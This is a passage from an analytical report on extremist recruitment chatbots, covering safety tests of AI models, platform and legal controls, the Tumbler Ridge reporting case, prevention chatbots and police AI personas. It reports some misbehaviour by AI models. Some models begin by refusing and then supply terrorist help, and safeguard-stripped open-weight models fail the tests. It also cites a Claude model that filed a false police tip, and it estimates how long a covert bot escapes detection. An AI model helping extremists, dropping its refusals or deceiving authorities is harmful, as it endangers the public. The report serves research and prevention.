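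Lack of technical skill is less of a barrier than it might seem. Allen describes a man in Massachusetts who used a victim's personal data to make three explicit chatbots that impersonated her and told strangers where she was. He made them as part of a harassment campaign, apparently without an organisation behind him. A determined individual can therefore make a persona bot, and many extremists must be at least as capable.

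Getting people to talk to the bot is harder. Allen points out that until such bots can seek out users on a large scale, a recruit has to find one and choose to keep talking. This is Yeo's problem of first contact again. A group could put its bot where sympathisers already gather, but it may also have human supporters there who are glad to talk for free, as Alex's friends were.

Extremists also have reasons to distrust conversational AI. A recruiter who has spent years studying doctrine may be horrified when his software gets it wrong. Hall suggests that security risks may make groups hesitate to use online AI services for attack planning until offline models are readily available. The same worry would apply to recruiting, since the provider would hold a record of every conversation. Capable open-weight models that run on a group's own machines have now reduced this obstacle. Boko Haram's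 factions used the big commercial chatbots despite the risk.

Groups may also see little to gain from recruitment bots. If Hegghammer is right that vetting limits secret groups, a bot that brought in more applicants would mostly add work for the people who vet them. Boko Haram's leaders assigned their trained AI users to fighting, which suggests they saw more value there than in recruitment, although HSToday doesn't report how they made the choice.

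The trust explanation works much less well for incitement, which needs no vetting. It predicts that incitement bots should appear before bots that recruit members. Nobody has publicly documented an incitement bot, which suggests that something else is also holding extremists back, such as the difficulty of first contact or simple inertia. Such bots may also exist without anyone having noticed them.

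### How much a hidden deployment would show

The Boko Haram study suggests that what researchers can see online is an unreliable guide to how extremists use AI. In June 2025 the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), a research network, published an article that called terrorist groups' use of AI in Africa "emerging, with little sophistication" and cited a report that ISWAP was using AI to edit videos and written messages (GNET, 2025). According to Juelich's interviewees, foreign trainers had by then been visiting ISWAP's camps for about two years.

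Juelich learned about the 2023 training only by interviewing people who had been there. According to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she told reporters that this had taken almost a decade of work on the movement and a great deal of trust-building. Her *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026, so the public heard of the training about three years after it happened. Few other groups have a researcher who knows them so well.

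Boko Haram's AI units worked inside the organisation, where a few trusted people knew about them. But a recruiting bot has to talk to outsiders, any of whom might be a journalist, a worried teenager or a police officer, so it becomes harder to keep secret as it talks to more people.

A simple calculation shows how much the number of users matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one user in 1,000 recognises the bot for what it is and makes it public. If users act independently, the chance that the bot is still secret after talking to *n* people is 0.999 to the power *n*:

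- After 100 people, the chance is about 90%.
- After 1,000 people, it is about 37%.
- After 5,000 people, it is less than 1%.

The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against a large deployment but almost no evidence against a small one. Someone who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that a bot with 5,000 users existed should lower that to below 1% after hearing of none. For a bot with 100 users, the estimate should fall only to about 48%. If AI did nearly all the talking, the six recruiters in the earlier example could handle 1,800 people a week and would pass 5,000 in less than three weeks. On these assumptions, mass automation of the kind that worries Yeo and Kunst would be difficult to hide for long.

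The calculation's assumed exposure rate of one user in 1,000 may be too high. If only one in 10,000 exposed the bot, it would have a 61% chance of staying secret after 5,000 conversations. The rate could easily be that low, because most people who write to an extremist account have reasons not to go to the police. A good persona bot would also pass for a person, so someone who did report it would say that a recruiter had contacted him, and the police might record the case as ordinary online grooming.

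Some evidence might also never reach a court, and much of the detail about IS's recruiters came from trials. Hall concluded that in the UK a private conversation with a chatbot that promotes terrorism is not in itself a terrorism offence, unless it amounts to preparing an attack or leaves the user with instructional material. But when somebody plans an attack, the police seize his phone and read his chats. Investigators are therefore much more likely to discover an attacker's conversations with an ordinary chatbot than an extremist's bot that has talked to a hundred people who have done nothing illegal. The known cases would look like the ones in ICCT's study even if a few small recruiting bots were also running.

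Allen suggests watching for earlier signs, such as communities that develop ideological chatbots and extremists who discuss using them to recruit. The November 2025 post is an example of the second. A group that relies on sympathisers to find its bot has to tell them where it is, so outsiders may well first learn of the bot from an advertisement to the group's own supporters.

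## How platforms, AI developers and laws change the cost

A group running a recruiting bot needs a model to write the messages, an account to send them from and a private place to continue the conversation. AI companies control the best models and social media companies control most of the accounts, so both can make the bot more expensive to run. Private conversations are much harder to police. Laws mostly target the companies, which regulators can find and fine, because a group that already breaks terrorism laws is unlikely to obey rules about chatbots.

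### Refusals and bans at AI companies

The large AI companies forbid extremist use of their models, train the models to refuse it and close the accounts of people who try. Some companies' models refuse more reliably than others. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 mostly ignored an instruction to argue for a conspiracy theory, while models from three other companies followed it.

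Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) is the first public test built specifically for terrorist misuse. The organisation, a London non-profit that helps platforms find terrorist material, collected almost 2,500 answers from 27 models, asking each question once with no follow-up. About a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they began by refusing but then supplied the material.

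ICCT writes that a third of the models in the test gave useful help, but the figure in the release is a third of the answers, which could have come from nearly all 27 models. *Guardrails Under Test*, a longer article on the same test, gives the number of models for one category. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 gave at least one answer that went beyond publicly available information.

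The finding that three in five models failed comes from a later, larger test of more than 130 models, which CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported in October. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 overall. This standard is strict, since a model that refused 99% of the time would still have about a 63% chance of giving at least one such answer in 100 requests (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The two results can both be true because the July test measured how often models help, while the October test measured how many are reliable.

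The July average also includes two models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model answered about the same number of questions and all of these two models' answers were useful, excluding them would lower the average from about 33% to 28%, so most of the problem lay with unmodified models.

Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had similar results with the best-known products. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators obtained feasible attack plans from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini within 12 hours. They tested each platform only once, in April 2026, and the companies say they have improved their safeguards since.

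These tests mostly measure help with attacks, for which one safeguard failure may be enough, but a recruiting bot needs safeguards to fail every day for months. If a model refuses one extremist message in 20, the chance of getting 100 such messages without a refusal is less than 1%. A refusal in the middle of a friendship could reveal that the recruit is talking to a machine. Unreliable safeguards could therefore still take up a good deal of a recruiter's time, unless his software handled the refusals.

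But much of a recruiter's conversation contains nothing a model would refuse to write. Alex's first contacts asked about her family, and the AI in the week-long scam experiment was just friendly. A model is most likely to refuse when the conversation turns to doctrine or violence, and by then the target may already trust the bot. Testing for this requires evaluating whole conversations. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark, still in development, in which a simulated user vulnerable to radicalisation talks to a chatbot and evaluators score the whole exchange.

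Account bans matter to a group that needs the same service for months, because a ban interrupts all the group's conversations at once. But a banned user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. AI companies can ban people only from their own services, and a group can run some capable models without using those services.

### Models that no company can withdraw

The developer of a closed model runs it on its own computers, so it can see what users ask, change the model's behaviour and block users. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can copy once the developer has published it. People with enough computing power can then run it privately and retrain it, and the developer can't recall the copies or see what people do with them.

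Safety training doesn't reliably survive modification. Every model stripped of its safeguards failed the October test, according to Anadolu Agency's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). One small model from Meta scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 after modification. The researchers found more than 29,000 entries advertising uncensored or unprotected models on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. An entry isn't necessarily a distinct or working model, so the figure is a better indication of demand than of the number of dangerous systems.

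*Guardrails Under Test* mentions two limits on this threat. Removing a model's safeguards can make it perform worse, and the largest open models need far more computing power than an individual has at home. Individuals would not need that computing power if someone hosted a model without safeguards as an online service in a country that tolerated it. A recruiter may not need the largest models, since extra training made a small open-weight model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one from 2024.

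Fringe chatbots also avoid the problem of refusal, because the companies running them want them to promote their views. Gab's Arya openly promoted the company's views in the ISD tests, and Gab has no reason to ban users for agreeing.

A ban on open-weight models would have serious drawbacks, because companies and governments use them to keep data private, save money and avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Tech Against Terrorism doesn't want a ban and instead proposes that developers test whether safeguards survive tampering before they publish a model, and that governments restrict the circulation of versions with the safeguards removed. Hugging Face objects that some of the organization's proposals could undermine open research. Restricting circulation would make these versions harder for a casual user to find, but would do less against a group that already had copies.

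There is little evidence that extremists are running models stripped of their safeguards on private hardware. *Guardrails Under Test* describes this setup as close to an ideal terrorist technology because it is cheap and unobserved. But according to Anadolu Agency, the October study found no sign that extremist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. Boko Haram's factions used the big commercial services even though these keep records. For now, company safeguards probably affect most extremists who use AI, because most people use whatever is convenient.

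### Accounts and messages from strangers

Whichever AI model an extremist group uses, it still needs an account that people will reply to. A platform can raise the cost of first contact by making accounts harder to get or by removing them sooner. Phone verification alone adds little to that cost, because passing a check costs about 10 cents on X or Instagram.

Limits on who can send messages may do more for teenagers. By default, Instagram lets teenagers receive private messages only from people they follow or are already connected to. A bot that messaged 10,000 of them would reach almost nobody, however many accounts it used. This matters because minors in the jihadist cases radicalised online more often than adults did. The limit doesn't protect a minor who follows the account first, and it wouldn't have protected Alex, who was 23.

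These limits also depend on the platform knowing who is a minor. Since December 2025, Australia has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, and platforms there and elsewhere now estimate ages from photographs, documents or behaviour. All these methods make mistakes, so children who pass as adults lose the protection, and an adult who passes as a child can get closer to children than before.

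Platforms also try to detect automated accounts from their behaviour, such as writing to many strangers and getting few replies. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. X removed about half the fake accounts and interactions in NATO StratCom COE's test, but AI accounts that researchers ran on ChangeMyView, with a person checking each comment, went unexposed for months. A recruiting bot that spoke to a few people at length would be more like the ChangeMyView accounts.

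### What suspensions did to IS on Twitter

The best evidence on account removal comes from Twitter's suspension of IS supporters in 2014 and 2015. J.M. Berger and Jonathon Morgan counted supporters' accounts for the Brookings Institution in late 2014 and found at least 1,000 suspensions between September and December, concentrated among accounts that posted often and had many followers. IS's material spread much less widely on the platform afterwards. In 2015, Berger and Heather Perez studied English-speaking supporters and found that those who kept returning with new accounts lost a large share of their followers. In February 2016, Twitter said it had suspended more than 125,000 accounts since mid-2015, mostly related to IS.

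The suspensions hurt broadcast propaganda most, because a broadcaster depends on an audience that takes months to build. They seem to have disrupted one-to-one recruitment less. Alex's contact with IS supporters began in August 2014 and continued throughout the first wave of suspensions, with several dozen accounts still available to talk to her. A recruiter who has moved someone to a private app can stay in touch with them after losing his Twitter account.

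Berger and Morgan also warned that suspensions could make newcomers radicalise faster. The remaining supporters were talking more to one another and less to anyone else, so a newcomer might meet fewer objections. Many supporters later moved to Telegram, where ordinary users were less likely to come across them or argue with them. Nobody measured whether this made any individual more extreme. Suspensions probably reduced the number of people who encountered IS by chance, but left those who sought it out hearing from a narrower range of people.

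Recovering from a suspension would take a bot's operator less work than it takes a human recruiter, since software could set up the new profile. But that profile would have no history or followers, so removing accounts remains useful against bots that approach strangers. Its effect depends on platforms removing accounts faster than the group can replace them.

### What platforms cannot see

The controls that work best against propaganda are of little use once someone replies to a recruiter. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, runs a shared database of known extremist images and videos. A platform that finds a propaganda video shares a short code made from it, called a hash, so that other platforms can recognise the video when somebody uploads it. *When AI Agents Recruit* warns that AI could swamp such databases with slightly different versions of existing material.

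Platforms cannot detect a recruiting bot's messages by matching them against earlier copies in a database, because the bot writes each message for one person. They can use software that classifies new text by its meaning, but a kind message to a lonely man looks the same whether a recruiter or a friend wrote it.

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, so the platform can't examine its content. The platform may still know which accounts are in contact and when, and it can act if the recipient reports the conversation. The FBI was able to count the messages between one of the Garland gunmen and a terrorist overseas but couldn't read them. Removing encryption would expose everyone else's private messages, including those of journalists and people hiding from violent partners, to companies, governments and hackers.

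If a group connected a commercial chatbot to an encrypted app, the app's owner couldn't read the conversation but the AI company could, because its computers would have to process each message to answer it. If the group ran an open-weight model on its own machine, no AI company could read the messages. AI companies can also read what users confide to ordinary chatbots when no extremist group is involved, which raises the question of when they should tell the police.

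### When a company should call the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and a staff member at the local secondary school before shooting herself. Her motive is still under investigation and she had not joined any extremist group, so this was not a case of recruitment, but if a recruit confided in a chatbot, its owner would face much the same decision.

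The main events before the shooting are not in dispute. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required before it would contact the police. The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. The company found it only after the shooter's name became public. DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

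The dispute is over how OpenAI made its decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints that people who were at the school filed in September, following seven from victims' families in April. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the shooter a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies that the head of that team, Chris Lehane, was involved in the original decision, and says that political or public relations concerns play no role in such cases. No court has ruled on the allegations.

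The public has not seen the whole record of the conversations either. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, "could have prevented the tragedy". The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand over the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating, partly to find out whether ChatGPT's replies could have influenced the shooter's behaviour. In October OpenAI asked a court to review the commissioner's order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

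It is hard to know what a call to police would have achieved. They had already visited the shooter's home several times over her mental health, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. A warning about violent conversations might have made them more cautious about returning the guns, or might only have led to another visit. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an American man with conspiring with her. If the charge is true, she shared her intentions with a person as well as a chatbot.

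The word "imminent" was a large part of the problem. OpenAI decided not to report the account eight months before the attack, when even a serious planner might not have chosen a date. It has since loosened its criteria so that a user need not mention all three of a target, a method and a time, and O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account under the new rules. This seems a clear improvement, because few people planning violence would give a chatbot all three.

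The argument against reporting more users to the police is that most of them would never have hurt anyone. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, quotes OpenAI's argument that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. Users who feared a police visit might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and some of them would miss good advice.

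The strength of this objection depends on how many similar accounts OpenAI reviews, a figure it has not published. Suppose it reviewed 2,000 a year, and the owners of two would go on to commit attacks. If police spent five hours on each account, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time officers, and most people would think that worthwhile. If the number were 200,000, the same policy would need about 600 officers and would send police to nearly 200,000 people who posed no danger.

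Extremist conversations would make this even harder. A user who praised IS for months without mentioning violence would not meet the old threshold, and probably not the new one. Lowering it enough to include him would mean reporting people for their opinions, which the police in many countries should not act on. A company could instead close the account or direct the user to help, but nobody outside the company would learn from either step that he was becoming more extreme.

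Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the people overseeing these safety systems are the same ones who make money from them. Letting an outside auditor review a sample of the cases that companies chose not to report would help address this concern without requiring companies to report every case.

### What the law requires

Several laws now cover parts of the problem. Most deal with public content or commercial chatbots, so they apply more to radicalisation without a recruiter than to a bot that an extremist group runs.

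| Law | In force since | Main duty relevant here | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation | June 2022 | Platforms must remove public terrorist content within an hour of an official order | Private messages |
| UK Online Safety Act, illegal content duties | March 2025 | Covered services must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | Some standalone chatbots |
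| New York companion law | November 2025 | Companions must remind users that they are not human and have a procedure for signs of self-harm | Violence against others |
| California companion law | January 2026 | Similar, with extra protection for minors | Violence against others |
| EU AI Act, disclosure duty | August 2026 | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | Groups that ignore the law |

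The UK's Online Safety Act regulates search engines and services on which users share material with one another. Ofcom, the regulator, has said this includes a site where users make chatbots for others to talk to, as on Character.ai. A chatbot that only talks with one user at a time and doesn't search the web can fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's illegal content duties.

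Even then, something in the conversation would have to be illegal. Hall has pointed out that only a person can commit a terrorism offence, and it is hard to say who is responsible for what a chatbot writes. In his 2025 report he proposed an offence of creating or possessing a program specifically designed to stir up hatred on grounds such as race or religion. This would let police act before anyone had used a recruiting bot. But prosecutors would have to prove what the maker intended, which is unclear for most of the extremist characters on companion platforms. The offence would also have little effect on a company such as Gab, which operates in the US, where the constitution protects much hateful speech.

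Since February 2025, EU law has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A bot that secretly groomed someone for violence would probably break this ban, but to enforce it the authorities would have to find the operator, who would by then be guilty of more serious crimes.

Telling people they are talking to an AI is more likely to affect recruitment through friendship than through argument, since an AI can still persuade people who know what it is. Law-abiding companies will tell their users, but users such as Chail already know, at least in principle, that their companion is software. Disclosure could most help people talking to an extremist's hidden bot, whose operator has no intention of telling them.

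American laws on AI companions respond mainly to suicides. California requires companions to have a procedure for users who talk about killing themselves, but not for users who talk about killing other people. Extending the requirement would be fairly simple, and it would apply where the need seems greatest, since Dukić and colleagues found that companions agreed with extreme statements more often than general-purpose chatbots did. Since 2019, California has also barred people from using undisclosed bots to mislead others into buying something or voting a certain way, but the law does not list recruitment to an extremist group.

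### Whether to ban first contact by AI

Yeo would go much further than any of these laws. He wants governments to ban AI agents from approaching people unasked, "whether for malicious or benign purposes", and from running invented identities on the open web. Under his proposal, platforms would link each account to a person, and developers would stop their agents from opening social media accounts, sending unsolicited messages or impersonating people.

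The advantage of such a broad ban is that nobody would have to prove extremist intent. A platform could remove an account for using software to write to strangers, without reading private messages or waiting for the conversation to turn to ideology. If developers complied, their products would no longer run such accounts by default, so a small group would need the skill to build that function itself or get around the restriction. This would raise the cost for amateurs, who are the main concern of the labour view.

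Groups that used open-weight models could ignore the rules for developers, so enforcing the ban would depend on platforms identifying automated accounts. The ban also wouldn't stop a bot that waited for curious people to write first. Yeo's rule against invented identities would cover such a bot if it pretended to be human, but neither rule would cover a persona bot that waited and said it was a bot.

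Linking accounts to real people is the most effective part of the plan, but it also has the greatest drawbacks. A group would need a new person or a stolen identity to replace each account it lost, which could raise the price of a replacement from cents towards the $70 or more that scam compounds paid for identity documents. But everyone else would have to identify themselves too. In October 2025 Discord said hackers had obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through one of its contractors. Dissidents, abuse victims and people trying to leave extremist groups may be safe only while nobody can connect their account to their name. Platforms could let users post under a pseudonym and keep their identities on file, but a government could demand those records.

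A ban on AI first contact would also affect legitimate automated messages. A clinic might use an agent to contact patients who have missed a screening, and a small charity might use one to find donors. Few people would miss automated sales messages, but a rule that covers "benign" outreach would treat all these uses the same way. Spam laws in many countries restrict unsolicited marketing but allow messages to people who have a relationship with the sender, and the ban could make the same exception.

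A narrower rule than Yeo's would keep much of the benefit. Governments could forbid AI systems from starting private conversations with strangers while posing as human, and from starting them with minors at all. Platforms could enforce the ban on contacting minors with message limits that some already have, and adults would not need to hand over identity documents. Enforcement among adults would be weaker than under Yeo's plan, because platforms would still have to work out which accounts were automated. But so far nobody has documented an extremist bot that approaches strangers, and requiring every user to identify themselves would be a heavy burden to impose for protection against one.

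## What the same tools offer police and prevention workers

People who try to talk others out of extremism are as short of time as recruiters are. MIT Technology Review's *Fighting ISIS Online* (2015) quoted Humera Khan, head of Muflehun, a Washington think tank that works against Islamic extremism, as saying that the people doing this one to one online "number only in the tens". Accounts supporting IS outnumbered them by several orders of magnitude. The article also reported that the major programmes against IS mostly published messages instead of talking to individuals.

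Paul Dietrich, a programmer in Oregon, was one of the few who talked to them. He exchanged private Twitter messages with a man in Virginia who spoke of going to Syria and of forming a militia at home. Dietrich listened to his grievances, argued with him and suggested psychological help, which the man was seeking by the time the article appeared. One case isn't enough to establish that the messages led him to seek it. Mubin Shaikh, a former extremist in Toronto, and others who did similar work complained that they couldn't tell whether they were talking to the people most at risk or to people already beyond persuasion.

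### The Counter Conversations pilot

ISD, which later ran the tests of ten chatbots, tried to organise this work in 2015. Ten former extremists wrote on Facebook to about 160 people who openly expressed extremist views, and most replied. Frenett and Dow (2018) explain in *One to One Online Interventions* that the aim was to see whether such direct messages were workable at all.

*Counter Conversations* (Davey, Birdwell and Skellett, 2018) reports a larger trial, which Facebook helped to fund. ISD collected accounts that commented on pages popular with far-right or Islamist extremists, and software picked out those that used violent or dehumanising language. Staff then reviewed a sample by hand. Counsellors, former extremists and survivors of attacks sent the messages.

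| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Accounts collected from the pages | Over 42,000 |
| Accounts the software picked out | About 7,000 |
| Sample that staff reviewed | 1,600 |
| Chosen as candidates | 814 |
| Messaged | 569 |
| Replied | 112 |
| Exchanged at least five messages | 76 |
| Showed some sign of benefit | 8 |

One in five people replied, which is high for a message from a stranger and 20 times the illustrative reply rate in the earlier cost calculations. A recruiter who chose people this carefully might therefore pay far less per reply. People aged 18 to 30 replied over four times as often as those over 60. Davey and colleagues suspect that older users never saw the messages, which Facebook delivered to a secondary inbox.

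The signs of benefit were modest, such as a candidate saying that the conversation had changed his mind or asking to continue it by phone or in person. Two in five of those who said their minds might have changed stopped posting extremist material, but with only eight successes in all, that is two or three people, and they may have continued in private. ISD had no comparison group, and Davey and colleagues acknowledge that the messages could have hardened some people's views.

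The trial showed where staff time ran short. ISD never contacted 245 of its candidates because it had too few people to write to them. At the same success rate, a chatbot that wrote to all 245 would have produced three or four more signs of benefit. Reviewing the other 5,400 accounts the software had picked would have mattered more. If they resembled the sample, ISD would have had about 3,600 candidates and 50 signs of benefit. Software can't simply take over the reviewing, though, because staff kept only about half of the accounts it had picked.

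Reply speed also mattered. The worker who answered fastest kept more than 80% of conversations going, and the longest ran to over 500 exchanges. Former extremists were the most likely to get a first reply but completed the fewest conversations because they had other jobs. A chatbot could reply immediately at any hour, which is the best argument in these results for using one.

ISD's workers did not announce why they were writing, but they had to tell anyone who asked. All seven people who asked ended the conversation or became hostile, though the sample is small and people who ask may already be suspicious. Still, an honest chatbot would have to reveal that it was a machine as well as why it was there.

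### Chatbots for people who have not asked for help

*The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE*, by Kevin Blasiak of TU Vienna (2026), reviews what chatbots might add to preventing and countering violent extremism (P/CVE). Online prevention has so far relied on campaigns that answer extremist claims, prompts that make people pause before they post, and advertisements that steer users towards safer material or support services. Organisers mostly count clicks and other brief reactions, which give little evidence of whether anyone's views or behaviour changed later.

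Chatbots could keep a person talking after a single click and eventually refer them to a human. The evidence for this comes from mental health, where chatbots based on cognitive behavioural therapy have kept people engaged and encouraged them to seek help offline. The idea remains largely untested in extremism prevention. Blasiak's own research had reached the stage of workshops with practitioners and controlled experiments with early versions. The mental-health results may not carry over, since many people who open a therapy app already want to feel better.

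Practitioners in the workshops all agreed that a chatbot should support human relationships and never replace them. They feared that someone who learned too late that a "person" was an AI might never seek help again. They also had no common procedure for a chatbot to follow. Practitioners in Germany described local far-right scenes that differed between east and west, and organisations had different rules for when to step in.

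The greatest difficulty is starting the conversation. People in the early stages of radicalisation are often ambivalent, defensive or afraid of stigma, and the available software is better at classifying posts than at identifying people at risk. Alex went looking for people who could explain IS to her, but few sympathisers look for a program that will disagree with them, so first contact is harder for prevention workers than for recruiters. Yeo's proposed ban on unsolicited messages from AI agents would add to the difficulty by forbidding an automated version of ISD's outreach.

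General-purpose chatbots avoid this problem because people already confide in them. Claude consistently calmed the conversations in ISD's later tests, and other chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories in experiments. Neither result shows that a calmer answer keeps anyone out of an extremist group. A committed extremist can switch to a chatbot that agrees with him, but someone who is only half persuaded may not bother. Ordinary chatbots trained to respond this way may therefore reach more people than any prevention bot.

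Governments have published little about what works. In May 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked for the British government's assessment of AI tools for detecting and preventing extremist recruitment online. The minister replied that the Home Office was using AI to improve "business delivery" and would keep testing it, but gave no assessment of the tools (Parallel Parliament, *Radicalism*, 2026).

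### Police personas

Some American police forces have bought bots that pose as people and talk to suspects. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* reported in April 2025 that forces near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for Overwatch, a product of the New York company Massive Blue. Its AI personas contact people by text message and on social media to gather intelligence. The intended targets included suspected traffickers, but also "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists.

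*AI Honeypots*, a critical account published by Criminal Legal News in August 2025, describes one of the detailed personas, a 25-year-old woman in Michigan with Yemeni parents who writes the right dialect of Arabic and uses the encrypted app Signal. IS looked for much the same combination of language, background and patience in its virtual planners.

The sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, reported that Overwatch had led to no arrests after six months and nearly half a million dollars, though his office was following a lead in an arson case. The lack of arrests is weak evidence about what the software can do, since intelligence work can take years. But when a county supervisor asked how the programme worked, the chief deputy declined to go into detail, citing trade secrets, so the officials who paid for Overwatch had no way to judge it.

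In more recent cases, police use AI to disguise the undercover officer's appearance while the officer handles the conversation on which the case depends, the same division of work that the scam compounds used. In October 2026, Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026) summarised a 404 Media report on an arrest by police in Livonia, Michigan. An officer set up a dating profile with an AI-generated picture of a teenage boy, exchanged messages with a man for days, and identified him partly through facial recognition. No court has yet tested the allegations in the affidavit. *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026) describes officers in Connecticut who use AI to look like minors. These are child-protection cases, and the target is a suspect who approaches a child.

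### Entrapment and people who have done nothing

Undercover work has always involved deceiving some innocent people, but its expense limited how many. An officer who can keep up only five false friendships has to choose the five with some care, while a force whose software can keep up 5,000 has much less reason to be selective and may start with people whose only known activity is protest, which the US Constitution protects. WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (August 2026) still treated the constitutional position as an open question.

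Entrapment is a separate problem. Under American federal law, a defendant can escape conviction if the government induced the crime and he was not already disposed to commit it. The Supreme Court overturned Keith Jacobson's conviction in 1992 because agents had spent 26 months writing to him under invented names before he ordered illegal material. Software could write that many letters with little labor. It also tends to agree with its user, so a police persona that answered Jaswant Singh Chail as his companion chatbot did would have encouraged the attack it was meant to detect.

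An AI conversation could in principle give a court better evidence than an informant's memory, because the system can save every word. Criminal Legal News points out that nobody outside the police knows whether Overwatch's logs are secure against tampering, or whether detectives can leave messages out. It also warns that police may hide a persona's role in producing a lead. Requiring prosecutors to disclose the complete log, including the persona's instructions, would address much of this concern.

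*Artificial Intelligence Agents in Counter-Extremism* (2025), a preprint, compares three possible kinds of agent: one that openly analyses public material, one that openly talks to people about religion and extremism, and one that does so covertly. It rejects the covert kind because of "insurmountable" legal, ethical and strategic barriers, especially under the EU AI Act. This overstates the legal barriers. The Act does not require systems authorised by law for investigating crime to disclose that they are AI, subject to safeguards, and it does not cover national security work. The strategic objection is stronger, because if software mistook religious scholars for extremists and police personas began building relationships with them, extremists could point to real persecution.

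Covert agents could also make people distrust open ones. A young man who has heard that police bots pose as friendly strangers has good reason to avoid a stranger offering help. ISD warned in 2018 that the public would probably object to government involvement in its kind of outreach. It also advised running such programmes only in countries where a referral would not expose the person to unlawful detention or torture.

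### Decoy recruits

Police could also use AI to waste a group's time. Informants are so dangerous to a secret group that it has to check every plausible applicant, and software could supply many plausible applicants.

The six recruiters in the earlier example can vet 12 candidates a week once AI holds their conversations. If three decoys arrived for every real candidate, and each took the full 15 hours to vet, the group would vet only three real candidates a week, fewer than the four it managed with no AI and no decoys. But a decoy with nobody behind it would fail at the first meeting. If it wasted only five hours before then, the group could still vet six real candidates a week.

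The group could respond by using its own software to question applicants, so the two sides' bots would talk to each other until a person had to appear. Police would then need officers to attend some of the meetings, which would bring back their labour costs.

Decoys may be more useful for finding recruiters than for wearing them out. If one in every 100 accounts that talked to a recruiting bot were a police decoy able to recognise it, the bot would have a 37% chance of going unnoticed after 100 conversations and less than a 1% chance after 500. This fits Berger's advice in *Step-by-Step Online CVE* that surveillance should generally focus on recruiters, not on everyone they contact. Police would turn to a target only when a recruiter's call to act seemed to be succeeding.

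Massive Blue sells Overwatch for gathering intelligence, not for flooding groups with false applicants, and a police force doing so would have good reason to keep it quiet. Phone companies have been more open about using a similar tactic against scammers. In 2024 the British company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI voice that poses as a talkative elderly woman to keep fraudsters on the line. The closest evidence on extremists comes from jihadist forums, where human agents spread distrust. AI decoys might do the same at lower cost.

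Decoys would also have side effects. Because they have to look like supporters, hundreds of them would make a movement seem larger and more active to a real newcomer. Police forces might spend months investigating each other's decoys. Groups might respond by requiring recruits to commit a crime to prove their sincerity, as 764 already does, or by turning to incitement.

Police are vulnerable to the same tactic. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (October 2026) reported that Claude had submitted a false tip through a police website about unsolved murders. A spam filter removed it before detectives saw it. Somebody who sent thousands of carefully written false tips about extremists might get some past the filter, and each of those would take an investigator's time.

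### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The experts Kelley and colleagues convened expected generative AI to strengthen both attackers and defenders. They thought attackers would pull ahead of existing defences at first, and that defenders would later catch up with better tools for detection, investigation and persuasion. The forecasts came from people who work in defence, some of them for the companies that sell the tools.

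Recruiters can tolerate more mistakes than police or prevention workers can. If software flagged 690 people for every potential recruit, as in the earlier screening example, a recruiter could write to all of them at little cost. A police force that did so undercover would deceive 689 people who were not potential recruits, and an open prevention programme would tell them that it suspected them of extremism. An extremist group also needs only a few successes. If ten of a country's sympathisers are going to attack and prevention workers dissuade three, which would be an excellent result, seven will still attack.

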